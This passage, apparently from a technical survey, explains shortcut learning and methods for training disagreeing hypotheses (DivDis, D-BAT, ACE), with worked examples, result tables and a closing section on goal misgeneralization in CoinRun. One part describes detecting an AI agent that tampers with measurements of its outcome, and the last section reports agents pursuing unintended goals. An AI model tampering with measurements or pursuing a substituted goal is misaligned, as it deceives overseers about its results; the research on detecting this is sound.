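A concept can also survive in a form that a search for directions would miss. Suppose two internal values, each +1 or −1, are equal in biographies of women and opposite in biographies of men. Each value has the same average for both groups, so methods that remove linear information have nothing to remove, but a later layer can still recover gender by comparing the values. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) makes this objection to linear erasure and proposes a non-linear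 method. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) finds that a concept becomes steadily harder to recover as the method keeps fewer dimensions of the representation, but discarding dimensions can also discard other information.

### Directions with mixed or mistaken meanings

Networks often store features in overlapping directions, so removing a banned feature's direction can damage a permitted one. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if two unit-length directions have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, removing one leaves a share $1-\rho^2$ of the other's squared length, or 64% at $\rho = 0.6$. A different linear operation can delete the banned direction and keep the permitted one intact, but it must magnify some activations by at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This factor is 1.25 at $\rho = 0.6$ and 7.1 at $\rho = 0.99$. If the directions coincide, no linear operation can separate them.

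People cannot sensibly judge a unit that represents several concepts at once. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used individual neurons, because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Even when they used balanced data to choose which neurons to remove, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%.

A judge can also mislabel a direction that has one clear meaning. Judges usually see only the passages that activate a feature most. If those all come from hospital biographies, a judge may call the feature "medicine" and keep it, even though it also responds, more weakly, to the word "she" in any passage. Wrongly removing a feature discards legitimate evidence, but a designer may notice the loss of accuracy, and retraining can sometimes repair it. There is no such warning when a judge wrongly keeps a shortcut, because every "she" in the training data is a nurse and the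 shortcut therefore doesn't reduce accuracy there.

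## Training several hypotheses that disagree

Penalties, masks and concept edits all rely on someone recognizing a bad feature, so a shortcut that nobody recognizes stays in the model. Alternatively, the designer can train several models that all fit the training data but give different answers on other inputs, and a person then chooses one after seeing where they differ. Nobody has to foresee the shortcut, but one of the models has to have learned the intended rule.

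Training the same network several times rarely produces models that rely on different features, because every run has the same simplicity bias. Lee and colleagues showed this with points in three dimensions. Independently trained models all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three coordinates, while models trained to disagree came much closer to using one coordinate each. The ordinary ensemble that scored 34.8% on the worst group of Waterbirds reached only 36.0% when labels from the target data were used to pick the better of its two networks, because both relied on the background.

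### Penalizing what earlier models used

Ross and colleagues proposed an early solution in 2017, which they called "find another explanation". It uses their gradient penalty but generates the masks automatically:

1. Train a model without a mask.
2. Compute its input gradients on the training data, and mark every feature whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one.
3. Train a new model with a penalty on gradients at the marked features.
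4. Add the features that the new model uses most to the mask, and repeat until accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing.

An expert then inspects the models. On the four-colour images, where two rules fit the data, the first two models learned one rule each. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as expected when no third rule exists. On Decoy MNIST, the second model matched the accuracy of a network trained on digits without the grey squares, although nobody had marked the squares. But by the last round, some models had started to use the squares again. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the most influential words changed from model to model. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

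The procedure works best if each model relies on one feature. In the two-feature example, ordinary training with weight decay gives the animal and the background a weight of 2 each. Their gradients are equal, so step 2 marks both, and the penalty discourages the next model from using either. The only accurate model left is the original one, which mixes both features and gives a cow on sand a 50% probability of being a camel.

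### Perpendicular gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, instead trained a set of models together and penalized pairs whose gradients point the same way. For two models $g_1$ and $g_2$, the penalty at a training input $x$ is

$$\nabla_h g_1(x)\cdot\nabla_h g_2(x),$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ stand for the models' top scores, and $h$ is the representation of $x$ that both receive from a fixed encoder. The penalty is zero when the gradients are perpendicular.

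In the two-feature example, each model's gradient is proportional to its weights on the animal and the background. Weights of (4, 0) and (0, 4) are perpendicular, and both models fit the training data. The same is true of (5, −1) and (0.67, 3.33), but weight decay favours the first pair because its squared weights add up to 32 instead of about 38. Training therefore produces one model that uses only the animal and one that uses only the background.

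Perpendicular gradients guarantee much less when there are thousands of inputs. One model could rely on the grass on the left of a photograph and another on the grass on the right, and their gradients would be perpendicular even though both models were classifying by background. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *Agree to Disagree*. They tested the penalty on images of two stacked digits, either of which predicted the label. With two models, they could not get good accuracy from the harder digit without losing accuracy on ordinary test images. They add that more models might have helped, since Teney and colleagues used up to 96.

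### DivDis: independent answers on target data

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, compares the models' predictions on unlabelled target data instead of their gradients. A single network processes each image, and each hypothesis is a separate final layer, called a head. For heads $f_1, \dots, f_N$, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(f_i).$$

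The first term, $C$, is the usual cross-entropy on labelled training data, which makes every head fit the labels. The second, $I$, is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the target data:

$$I(f_i,f_j)=\sum_{u,v}p(u,v)\,\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p_i(u)\,p_j(v)}.$$

Here $p(u,v)$ is the share of target images for which head $i$ answers $u$ and head $j$ answers $v$, while $p_i(u)$ and $p_j(v)$ are the shares for each head separately. The term is zero if knowing one head's answer does not help predict the other's.

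The third term, $R$, compares how often each head predicts each label with an expected distribution, usually the label frequencies in the training data. A head that predicts the same label for every target image shares no information with any other head, so without $R$ it could minimize the second term and learn nothing new.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled training images and a batch of unlabelled target images.
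2. Compute each head's cross-entropy on the labelled batch.
3. Estimate the other two terms from the heads' predicted probabilities on the target batch.
4. Update the whole network to reduce the weighted sum.

When training ends, a person labels a few target images on which the heads disagree, and the designer keeps the most accurate head.

### The mutual-information term worked by hand

Suppose the designer has banned the coat texture *c* in the cow-and-camel example, and the target data contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Four rules fit the training data: *a* (the animal), *b* (the background), *a* AND *b*, and *a* OR *b*.

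If the heads learn *a* and *b*, each of the four combinations of answers occurs a quarter of the time. Each head answers "cow" half the time, so $p_i(u)\,p_j(v)$ is also a quarter for every combination. All the logarithms are therefore zero, which makes the mutual information zero.

If the heads learn *a* and *a* OR *b*, both answer "cow" for half the photographs and both answer "camel" for a quarter. For the remaining quarter, the camels on grass, *a* gives "camel" and *a* OR *b* gives "cow". Overall, *a* OR *b* answers "cow" three quarters of the time. The mutual information is

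$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{3/8}+\tfrac14\ln\frac{1/4}{3/8}+\tfrac14\ln\frac{1/4}{1/8}\approx 0.216 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs. The last column adds up the third loss term for the two heads, with equal numbers of cows and camels expected.

| Heads | Photographs on which they disagree | Mutual information | Regularization |
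|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *a* | 0% | 0.693 | 0 |
| *a* and *a* OR *b* | 25% | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| *a* AND *b*, and *a* OR *b* | 50% | 0.085 | 0.262 |
| *a* and *b* | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The loss is lowest for the animal rule (*a*) and the background rule (*b*). Counting disagreements alone could not have identified this pair, because *a* AND *b* disagrees with *a* OR *b* on exactly the same photographs as *a* does with *b*.

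### Opposite answers from the same feature

Heads can also disagree completely while using the same feature. Suppose the target photographs come from a new camera that leaves a recognizable tint. One head learns *b*, and the other follows the background in untinted photographs but reverses that answer in tinted ones. The second head fits the training data and contradicts *b* on every target photograph, but it still ignores the animal. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because of cases like this. Two heads that always give opposite answers have a mutual information of 0.693, the same as two identical heads, because each head's answer determines the other's.

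Minimizing mutual information can backfire if the target data contain only cows on sand and camels on grass. On those photographs, *a* and *b* always give opposite answers, so the intended pair gets the highest possible penalty. For this reason, Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information theoretically the wrong measure. Benoit and colleagues proved that, for a simple linear task, rewarding disagreement recovers the true rule if the shortcut is always wrong on the target data, and minimizing mutual information recovers it if the shortcut is right half the time.

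### D-BAT: one model after another

Pagliardini and colleagues' method, D-BAT, rewards disagreement directly. It first trains a model $h_1$ in the standard way. It then trains a separate model $h_2$ on the same labels, with an extra penalty for agreeing with $h_1$ on unlabelled data. For two classes, the penalty on one image is

$$\mathcal{A}(h_1,h_2)=-\log\left(p_1^{(0)}p_2^{(1)}+p_1^{(1)}p_2^{(0)}\right),$$

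where $p_1^{(0)}$ is the probability that $h_1$ gives to class 0, and so on. The sum in brackets is the probability that two answers drawn independently from the models' predictions would differ. If both models are 98% sure of the same answer, the penalty is 3.2. It falls to 0.69 if $h_2$ gives the classes even odds, and to 0.04 if $h_2$ is 98% sure of the opposite answer.

The method is based on a worst-case argument. Nobody knows the correct labels for the target data, but if the true rule fits the training data, the error of $h_1$ on the target data cannot exceed its largest disagreement there with any rule that fits. Training $h_2$ to disagree with $h_1$ as much as possible is a way to estimate that limit. Pagliardini and colleagues also prove that if two features predict the label equally well and $h_1$ uses only one, the best $h_2$ uses only the other. The proof assumes the unlabelled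 data consist of cases in which the two features conflict.

They found that training both models at once was unstable and tended to produce more complicated rules. The cow-and-camel example suggests why. The pairs (*a*, *b*) and (*a* AND *b*, *a* OR *b*) receive the same disagreement penalty, so joint training could learn either pair. In sequential training, if $h_1$ has already learned *b*, the best choice for $h_2$ is *a*. Sequential training also preserves the simplest rule, which may be the correct one.

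D-BAT does not prevent the camera problem, and its penalty rewards a model that reverses its answers on tinted photographs. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when distinguishing the unlabelled data from the training data is easier than learning a new feature.

### Results for DivDis

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on datasets where a shortcut predicted every training label. The table gives worst-group accuracy. "Best reweighting method" is the better of two methods that give more weight to training examples a model does badly on.

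| Label | Shortcut | Standard | Best reweighting method | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 49.3% | 73.5% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | Words such as "never" | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

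The four middle rows use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The comparison favours DivDis because the reweighting methods rely on training examples that contradict the shortcut, which these datasets lack, and do not use the unlabelled target images. Even so, DivDis did worse on wavy hair than standard training did. A fairer comparison is with other ways of training two hypotheses. On the bird task, Lee and colleagues' version of the perpendicular-gradient method scored 33.4%, about the same as the ordinary ensemble.

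They also used the composite images of a digit above a car or a truck, on which standard networks learn only the digit. When the digit was random, DivDis classified the vehicles with over 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for the other methods. Shah and colleagues obtained 95.4% from a network that saw only the vehicles.

An experiment tested whether the method could find more than two features. It used collages of four small images, each from a different dataset and each sufficient to predict the label. The table shows, for each of the four images, the highest accuracy that any model in the set reached using that image. Guessing would score 50%.

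| Collage size and method | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels, 16 models with perpendicular gradients | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| 16 × 16 pixels, DivDis with 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| 32 × 32 pixels, 16 models with perpendicular gradients | 99.8% | 49.6% | 52.0% | 49.7% |
| 32 × 32 pixels, DivDis with 4 heads | 96.5% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 52.7% |

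The gradient method found only the digits in the larger images, perhaps because the gradients had more ways to be perpendicular. DivDis handled the larger images, but it barely learned to use the photographs at either size.

Shortcuts in most real datasets have exceptions. On the original CelebA task, where the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, little better than chance. An older method, JTT, reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels, but only 40.6% when tuned on average accuracy. DivDis scored 55.0% either way, so its advantage is that it does not need group labels. Lee and colleagues note that the method cannot produce useful variety when only one rule fits the training data well. This may partly explain the weak CelebA result, but the original Waterbirds dataset also has exceptions, and DivDis scored between 81.0% and 85.6% on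 it.

DivDis was tested on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer. It trained on 455,954 labelled images and 600,030 unlabelled ones from a different hospital, then reached 90.4% accuracy on images from a new hospital. The best of five other methods that use unlabelled data reached 86.7%.

It was less successful on the X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the shortcut is the chest drain. For patients without a drain, AUC rose from 0.717 with standard training to 0.737, while for patients with one it barely changed (0.904 and 0.902). Lee and colleagues also chose the unlabelled X-rays so that half of them showed a drain, which required knowing about the shortcut.

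### Results for D-BAT

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with unlabelled images from the test conditions and, for most datasets, with images from other conditions. They trained two models and reported the one with the higher validation accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard | D-BAT, images from test conditions | D-BAT, other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour as shortcut | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
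| Clothing, digit as shortcut | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Vehicles, digit as shortcut | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds, average accuracy | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

For the coloured digits, the last column comes from a version with only five digits, on which standard training scored 27.1%.

Most of the gain on the vehicles disappeared when the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks. D-BAT also hardly helped on Office-Home, which has photographs and drawings of 65 kinds of object. Accuracy rose from 50.4% to 51.1%, which is within the variation between runs.

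The Camelyon17 result is harder to interpret because the best weight for the disagreement penalty was one millionth, so the penalty may have had little influence until $h_2$ already fitted the training data almost perfectly. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that large networks can easily find superficial ways to disagree, and that strong pressure to contradict a mostly correct $h_1$ would force $h_2$ to make errors.

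### Compute

The methods differ mainly in how much of the network the hypotheses share. DivDis roughly doubles the computation in each training step because it processes a second batch of images, but extra heads add little. In the collage experiment, going from two heads to four raised the number of parameters from 3,428 to 3,496, while eight models with perpendicular gradients had 27,152 in total. When Lee and colleagues made those eight models share most of their weights, the models learned only the digits.

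D-BAT trains every model separately and compares each new model with all the earlier ones. Training and the search for good settings took about two weeks on one V100 graphics processor for Waterbirds, Camelyon17 and Office-Home. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of training as computationally expensive and proposes a version that does not need a separate set of unlabelled data. "Find another explanation" also needs a full training run for every model, and its gradient penalty slows each run.

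### Later methods

Some recent work combines the hypotheses instead of choosing between them. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, study models that adapt to unlabelled test images by making their predictions more confident. They ran one such method five times on blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. Final confidence was nearly identical each time, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Their own method adapts several copies of a small part of the network, encourages them to differ and combines their predictions, which improved accuracy by one to four percentage points. Penalizing aligned gradients stabilized the results most. Combining hypotheses this way makes the system more reliable, but nobody decides which features it should use.

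Disagreement can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) uses a mutual-information penalty between heads to find images that belong to none of the known classes. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains five heads on a frozen network to disagree about blurred images. The disagreement term raised AUC for detecting unfamiliar images by 0.5 to 2.0 points.

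*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the dependence of DivDis and D-BAT on the mix of target data. The designer of an ACE model specifies only a minimum share of target inputs on which the hypotheses should differ. In each batch, training finds the inputs on which the two heads already disagree most and makes them disagree more confidently, without pushing them to disagree on the rest. If the true share is at least the specified minimum, the correct pair of hypotheses has the lowest possible loss.

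In practice, the minimum also has to be fairly close to the true share. Across six datasets, a minimum of 10% worked best when the two concepts differed on 10% of the target data, but its accuracy fell as they differed more often. A minimum of 50% worked best when they differed on at least half the data, but did poorly when they differed less often. On the original Waterbirds, the 50% minimum reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.9%, compared with 67.7% for DivDis, which is well within the variation between runs. Its other head was clearly better than that of DivDis, identifying the background with 90.7% accuracy compared with 72.9%. This would make it easier for a person to see what the two hypotheses stand for.

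Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to two small language models, CodeGen-350M and Pythia-1B, which had to judge whether an AI agent had achieved a good outcome or tampered with the measurements of it. The measurements in the trusted training data were always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "all the measurements are positive" fitted it equally well. About 10% of the untrusted examples involved tampering. Tampering can only make a bad outcome look good, so the designers could specify the direction of disagreement in advance. They could therefore choose the head they wanted, the one trained to answer "no" on the disputed cases, without labelled examples.

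ACE outperformed DivDis on both datasets, and both methods outperformed the simpler baselines. A method that probes for evidence of tampering did best, with AUCs of 0.985 and 0.961, though ACE came within 0.01 of it on one dataset. ACE did not use the separate measurements, so it might still work against an agent that leaves no trace of failed tampering.

But the camera problem remains. The untrusted examples were also harder than the trusted ones, which gave the heads another way to distinguish the two sets. Daniels and colleagues warn that hypotheses can learn to disagree based on unrelated features while still performing well on the labelled data.

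## Choosing among hypotheses, and when the intended one is missing

Training hypotheses that disagree produces only candidates. Someone still has to pick one, using information that isn't in the training data. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to do this with DivDis.

In active querying, the designer ranks the target images by how much the heads' predictions differ, measured as the sum of $|f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$ over all pairs of heads. A person labels the top few images, and the designer keeps the head that gets the most right. In random querying, the person labels a random sample of target images instead. The sample does not depend on the heads, so the person can label it before training starts, but they will waste some labels on images where the heads agree. Inspection requires no target labels. A person looks at heat maps of the regions each head uses and keeps the head that relies on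 the right ones.

### How many labels a choice takes

On the composite images of a digit above a car or truck, one actively chosen label was enough to pick the vehicle head, while random querying took about 32 labels. Inspecting heat maps also worked. On a training image where both heads gave the same answer, one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle.

On versions of Waterbirds and CelebA where the shortcut has no exceptions, DivDis with four target labels beat two other methods that had 128. One of these added the labelled images to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the network's last layer. DivDis had an advantage because it also used unlabelled target images, which the other methods did not. It still makes sense that DivDis would need far fewer labels, because it uses them only to choose between rules it has already learned.

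For random labels, Lee and colleagues prove a bound. Suppose there are $N$ heads, and the best has an error rate on the target data that is lower than the second best's by $\Delta$. Then

$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels are enough to pick the best head with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the cow-and-camel example, let the heads be *a* (the animal) and *b* (the background), and let the target data contain equal numbers of the four combinations of animal and background. The error rates are 0 and 1/2, so for 95% confidence the bound gives 36 labels. Five would do, because half the photographs separate the two heads and the chance that five random ones all fail to is 1 in 32. With a gap of 0.1 the bound rises to 877, though choosing wrongly would then matter less. The bound also holds if every head is bad, since it concerns only which one is best.

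### What one label leaves open

Suppose the designer has banned the coat texture *c*, which leaves *a*, *b*, *a* AND *b*, and *a* OR *b*. A person then labels a cow on sand, which rules out *b* and *a* AND *b* because both predict "camel". The remaining two, *a* and *a* OR *b*, disagree about camels on grass, so the person also has to label a camel on grass to choose between them.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives general limits on the number of queries this kind of search needs, for systems that have to work out which concept each internal output stands for. If $k+1$ candidates fit everything known and each query has $r$ possible answers, no strategy can guarantee success in fewer than $\log_r(k+1)$ queries, and querying every disputed item is always enough. For the cow-and-camel rules, both limits equal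 the number of labels given earlier, which was two with *c* banned and six without. Structure can reduce the number of queries needed, as in one of the paper's examples, where eight ways of assigning four digits to four outputs satisfy the known sums and two queries can settle all four digits. The theorem assumes that the intended candidate is among the $k+1$.

With only two trained heads, the designer cannot tell how much ambiguity remains. As noted earlier, if the heads are *a* OR *b* and *b*, a cow on sand leads the person to keep *a* OR *b*, and this looks as conclusive as choosing *a* over *b*. In both cases the label supplies at most one bit, enough to choose between two candidates but not to show that either is the intended one.

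If the heads are *a* AND *b* and *a* OR *b*, the winner depends on which photograph the person labels. A cow on sand favours *a* OR *b*, and a camel on grass favours *a* AND *b*. Labelling both leaves each head with one right answer and one wrong one, which shows that neither is correct. A designer should therefore check the winner's own score as well as its lead over the others.

The designer can also test the winning hypothesis on fresh, randomly chosen target images. If it gets 16 out of 16 right, the designer can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below 17%. *a* OR *b* has a 1% chance of passing this test if camels on grass make up a quarter of the target data, and a 72% chance if they make up 2%.

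Active learning, an older field, has a more thorough procedure. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes CAL, a 1994 algorithm that queries only points on which surviving hypotheses disagree. After receiving the label for a cow on sand, CAL would next query a camel on grass, because *a* and *a* OR *b* both survive and disagree on it. But this requires knowing what every surviving hypothesis would predict, including those nobody has trained, which is hard to establish for a deep network.

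Benoit and colleagues point out that no method of choosing can make up for a missing hypothesis. They therefore assumed a judge who always picks the best candidate, and studied when training produces a good candidate.

### Target inputs that separate the hypotheses

Their analysis uses the spurious ratio, the share of inputs on which the shortcut and the true rule agree. In Proposition 1, the inputs are points $(x_1, x_2)$ in a square centred on zero. The true label depends on whether $x_1$ is positive, and the shortcut depends on whether $x_2$ is negative. The training data come only from the two quarters of the square where these rules agree. Every hypothesis is a straight boundary through the centre, and the first model has learned the shortcut. The table shows what the second model learns with D-BAT, which rewards disagreement, and with a version of DivDis that, like D-BAT, trains its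 hypotheses one after the other.

| Spurious ratio of the target data | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The true rule | A diagonal boundary, 45° from the true one |
| 0.5 | The shortcut reversed | The true rule |

At a ratio of 0, the true rule contradicts the shortcut on every target input, so it earns D-BAT's full reward. The DivDis loss is lowest when the two models' answers are independent, which here means agreeing on half the inputs, and the diagonal boundary does that. At a ratio of 0.5, the true rule is itself independent of the shortcut, so DivDis finds it. D-BAT still rewards disagreement on the inputs where the shortcut is right. If the reward is strong enough, the second model reverses the shortcut everywhere, although this contradicts every training label. For ratios $r$ between these two, the DivDis boundary is off by an angle of

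$$\arctan\frac{1-2r}{1-r},$$

or about 34° at a ratio of 0.25.

Benoit and colleagues then varied the ratio for the digit-and-vehicle images. Each method did best at its predicted ratio and lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy at other ratios. Tuning the weight of the diversity penalty or adding hypotheses did not recover the lost accuracy. As the ratio approached 1, both methods fell to chance, because the target data no longer contained anything to separate the two rules.

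The losses were smaller on CelebA photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut.

| Spurious ratio | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Here the choice of method changed average accuracy by at most about three points, while having target images that contradict the shortcut raised it by 8 to 13. These averages may hide larger differences in the worst group. A designer who does not know the shortcut cannot measure the ratio, so it is hard to tell in advance which method suits the data.

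Pagliardini and colleagues tried to construct separating inputs by searching for small changes to the training inputs that make two models disagree. This worked for points in a plane but not for images, because a tiny change can nearly always make two deep networks disagree, whatever features they use.

Labels may also fail to catch a model that has merely learned to tell target inputs from training inputs, the failure the researchers warn about. In the earlier camera example, one head reversed the background rule in tinted photographs. If the target data contain only tinted photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass, that head classifies every photograph correctly, so no number of labels from these data would expose it. Yet the head would call a tinted cow on grass a camel. The spurious ratio here is 0, the setting in which D-BAT should work best. To catch the error, the designer would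 need some tinted photographs of animals on their usual backgrounds.

### A learner that can reach the intended rule

Even with good target data, a set of diverse hypotheses can fail to include the correct one. For example, *b*, *a* AND *b*, and *a* OR *b* all fit the training data, and every pair disagrees on at least half of the photographs with mismatched backgrounds. On those photographs, *b* is always wrong and the other two are right half the time, so none of the three does better than chance.

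Benoit and colleagues' Proposition 2 extends this to larger datasets using a construction from the theory of error-correcting codes. With 1,024 target images and two classes, there can be 2,047 hypotheses that fit the training data, disagree with one another on at least half the target images, and are each at most 50% accurate. Something besides diversity therefore has to steer training towards the intended rule, and in practice this is the network's architecture and pretraining.

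The next table shows how much these matter for worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, when the training data has no exceptions to the shortcut, and for average accuracy on Office-Home. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and ViT-B/16 is a transformer. MoCo-v2 and MAE are methods of pretraining without labels.

| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
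|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 15.0% | 25.0% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 36.1% | 49.4% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 57.2% | 22.7% | 79.2% | 70.7% |

Benoit and colleagues tried ten combinations, and using the second-best instead of the best lowered performance by 10 to 21 points. The best choice for Office-Home was among the worst for DivDis on Waterbirds, so a designer cannot just reuse what worked elsewhere.

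On Office-Home, pretraining and architecture mattered more than diversification. Switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 raised the accuracy of standard training from 58.3% to 75.9%, and D-BAT added another 3.3 points. On Waterbirds, where the shortcut fits every training example, D-BAT raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 30.1% to 67.7%.

Networks without pretraining found hypotheses that were wrong but consistent and easy to learn. Benoit and colleagues labelled Waterbirds images according to each hypothesis, trained two new networks on those labels, and measured how often the two agreed on unseen images. The agreement was 0.89 for a D-BAT hypothesis and 0.91 for a DivDis one, compared with 0.84 for the true rule and 0.55 for random labels. The D-BAT and DivDis hypotheses had worst-group accuracies of only 25.3% and 28.9%, so a designer cannot recognize the intended hypothesis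 by its consistency.

The best architecture can also depend on the target data. Benoit and colleagues tested D-BAT on CIFAR-10 with a fixed training set and two sets of unlabelled images that they built. With one set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using ResNet-18. With the other, it reached 55.4% using the fully connected network and 77.0% using ResNet-18.

Training more hypotheses did not help. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's best hypothesis scored 57.1% whether there were two hypotheses or five, and DivDis stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%. DivDis did worse with 64 heads than with a few, perhaps because averaging the penalty over so many pairs makes it hard to optimize. Extra heads did help Lee and colleagues on their four-image collages, where they knew there were four features to find. Going from two heads to four raised the best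 accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1%.

Diversification can also fail to produce much variety. Rubinstein and colleagues trained sets of five models on ImageNet and counted the different answers each set gave for lightly corrupted images. D-BAT and DivDis both averaged 1.04 answers per image, slightly fewer than the 1.09 from five independently trained models. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, a perfect judge choosing among the five would have scored 36.6% with D-BAT and 35.8% with DivDis, while a single ordinary model scored 37.9%. They trained only the last two layers of each network, so the models could use only features that the earlier layers already computed. Training whole networks might have produced more variety, but it would have taken much more computation.

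### A judge who can recognize the intended rule

To label an image, a judge needs to know the right answer but, unlike someone inspecting a head, does not have to perceive the feature it uses. Suppose the designer has not banned the texture, and the two heads are *a* and *c*. If the target data include a cow whose coat lacks the texture, the judge will label it "cow" without noticing anything unusual, and that label rules out *c*. Such a photograph is hard to get if every real cow has the texture, because nobody knows there is anything to edit out.

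Inspection does not help with *c*, because its heat map covers the cow's coat and looks much like a map for *a*. Inspection can also miss less well-hidden features. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers for X-rays and dog photographs to rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants saw either the predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation: heat maps, scores for named concepts, or the most influential training images.

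Participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts could not detect them with any of the explanations. Among those who had been warned, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible shortcuts. In the researchers' own measurements, heat maps could reveal a known, visible tag but were less effective for the blur, and they sometimes suggested a shortcut that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. Comparing two heads is also easier than judging one model, especially when the features occupy separate halves of the image, as the digit and the vehicle do.

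Judges can mislabel images too, and active querying is sensitive to this because so few labels decide the outcome. If a judge is wrong about one disputed image in ten, relying on a single label means choosing the worse of two heads 10% of the time. Taking the majority of five labels reduces this to about 1% if the errors are independent, but they may not be. Suppose one head detects skin cancer from a pattern that doctors cannot see, and the other relies on the colour of the lesion. Doctors who also judge by colour will make the same mistakes as the second head, so every additional label from them will favour it.

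## Why endorsed features do not settle the goal

Even a perfect restriction on features can leave a learner's goal undecided. In the cow-and-camel example, a person could ban the background because grass has nothing to do with being a cow. Agents that learn by trial and error often pose a harder problem. They may need to see every cue, so banning features would not settle which one they should pursue.

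### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in CoinRun, the platform game mentioned earlier. The paper defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but gets little reward, because it uses them to pursue a different goal from the intended one. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has lost its skills, which is a different failure.

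To separate the two failures formally, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The test for goal misgeneralization compares two probabilities of the agent's path. The first assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$. The second assumes that it is following some fixed rule $d$ for reacting to what it observes, without aiming at anything. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward function or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low and the first probability is higher than the second. In a small grid world, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99% chance of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for a path that mostly wandered. The calculation is impractical for larger environments,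 so in CoinRun the agent was judged by its behaviour.

A CoinRun agent starts at the left of a level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. After 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, the agent reliably reached the end. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end anyway. Shah and colleagues, who trained the shield-collecting agent described earlier, repeated the CoinRun experiment with ten training runs. Their agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they probably collected coins only when they happened to run into them.

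A little variety in training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and more random placement helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough. But the designer has to know that the coin's position needs to vary, and more variety can be necessary. An agent that had to find cheese in a maze kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

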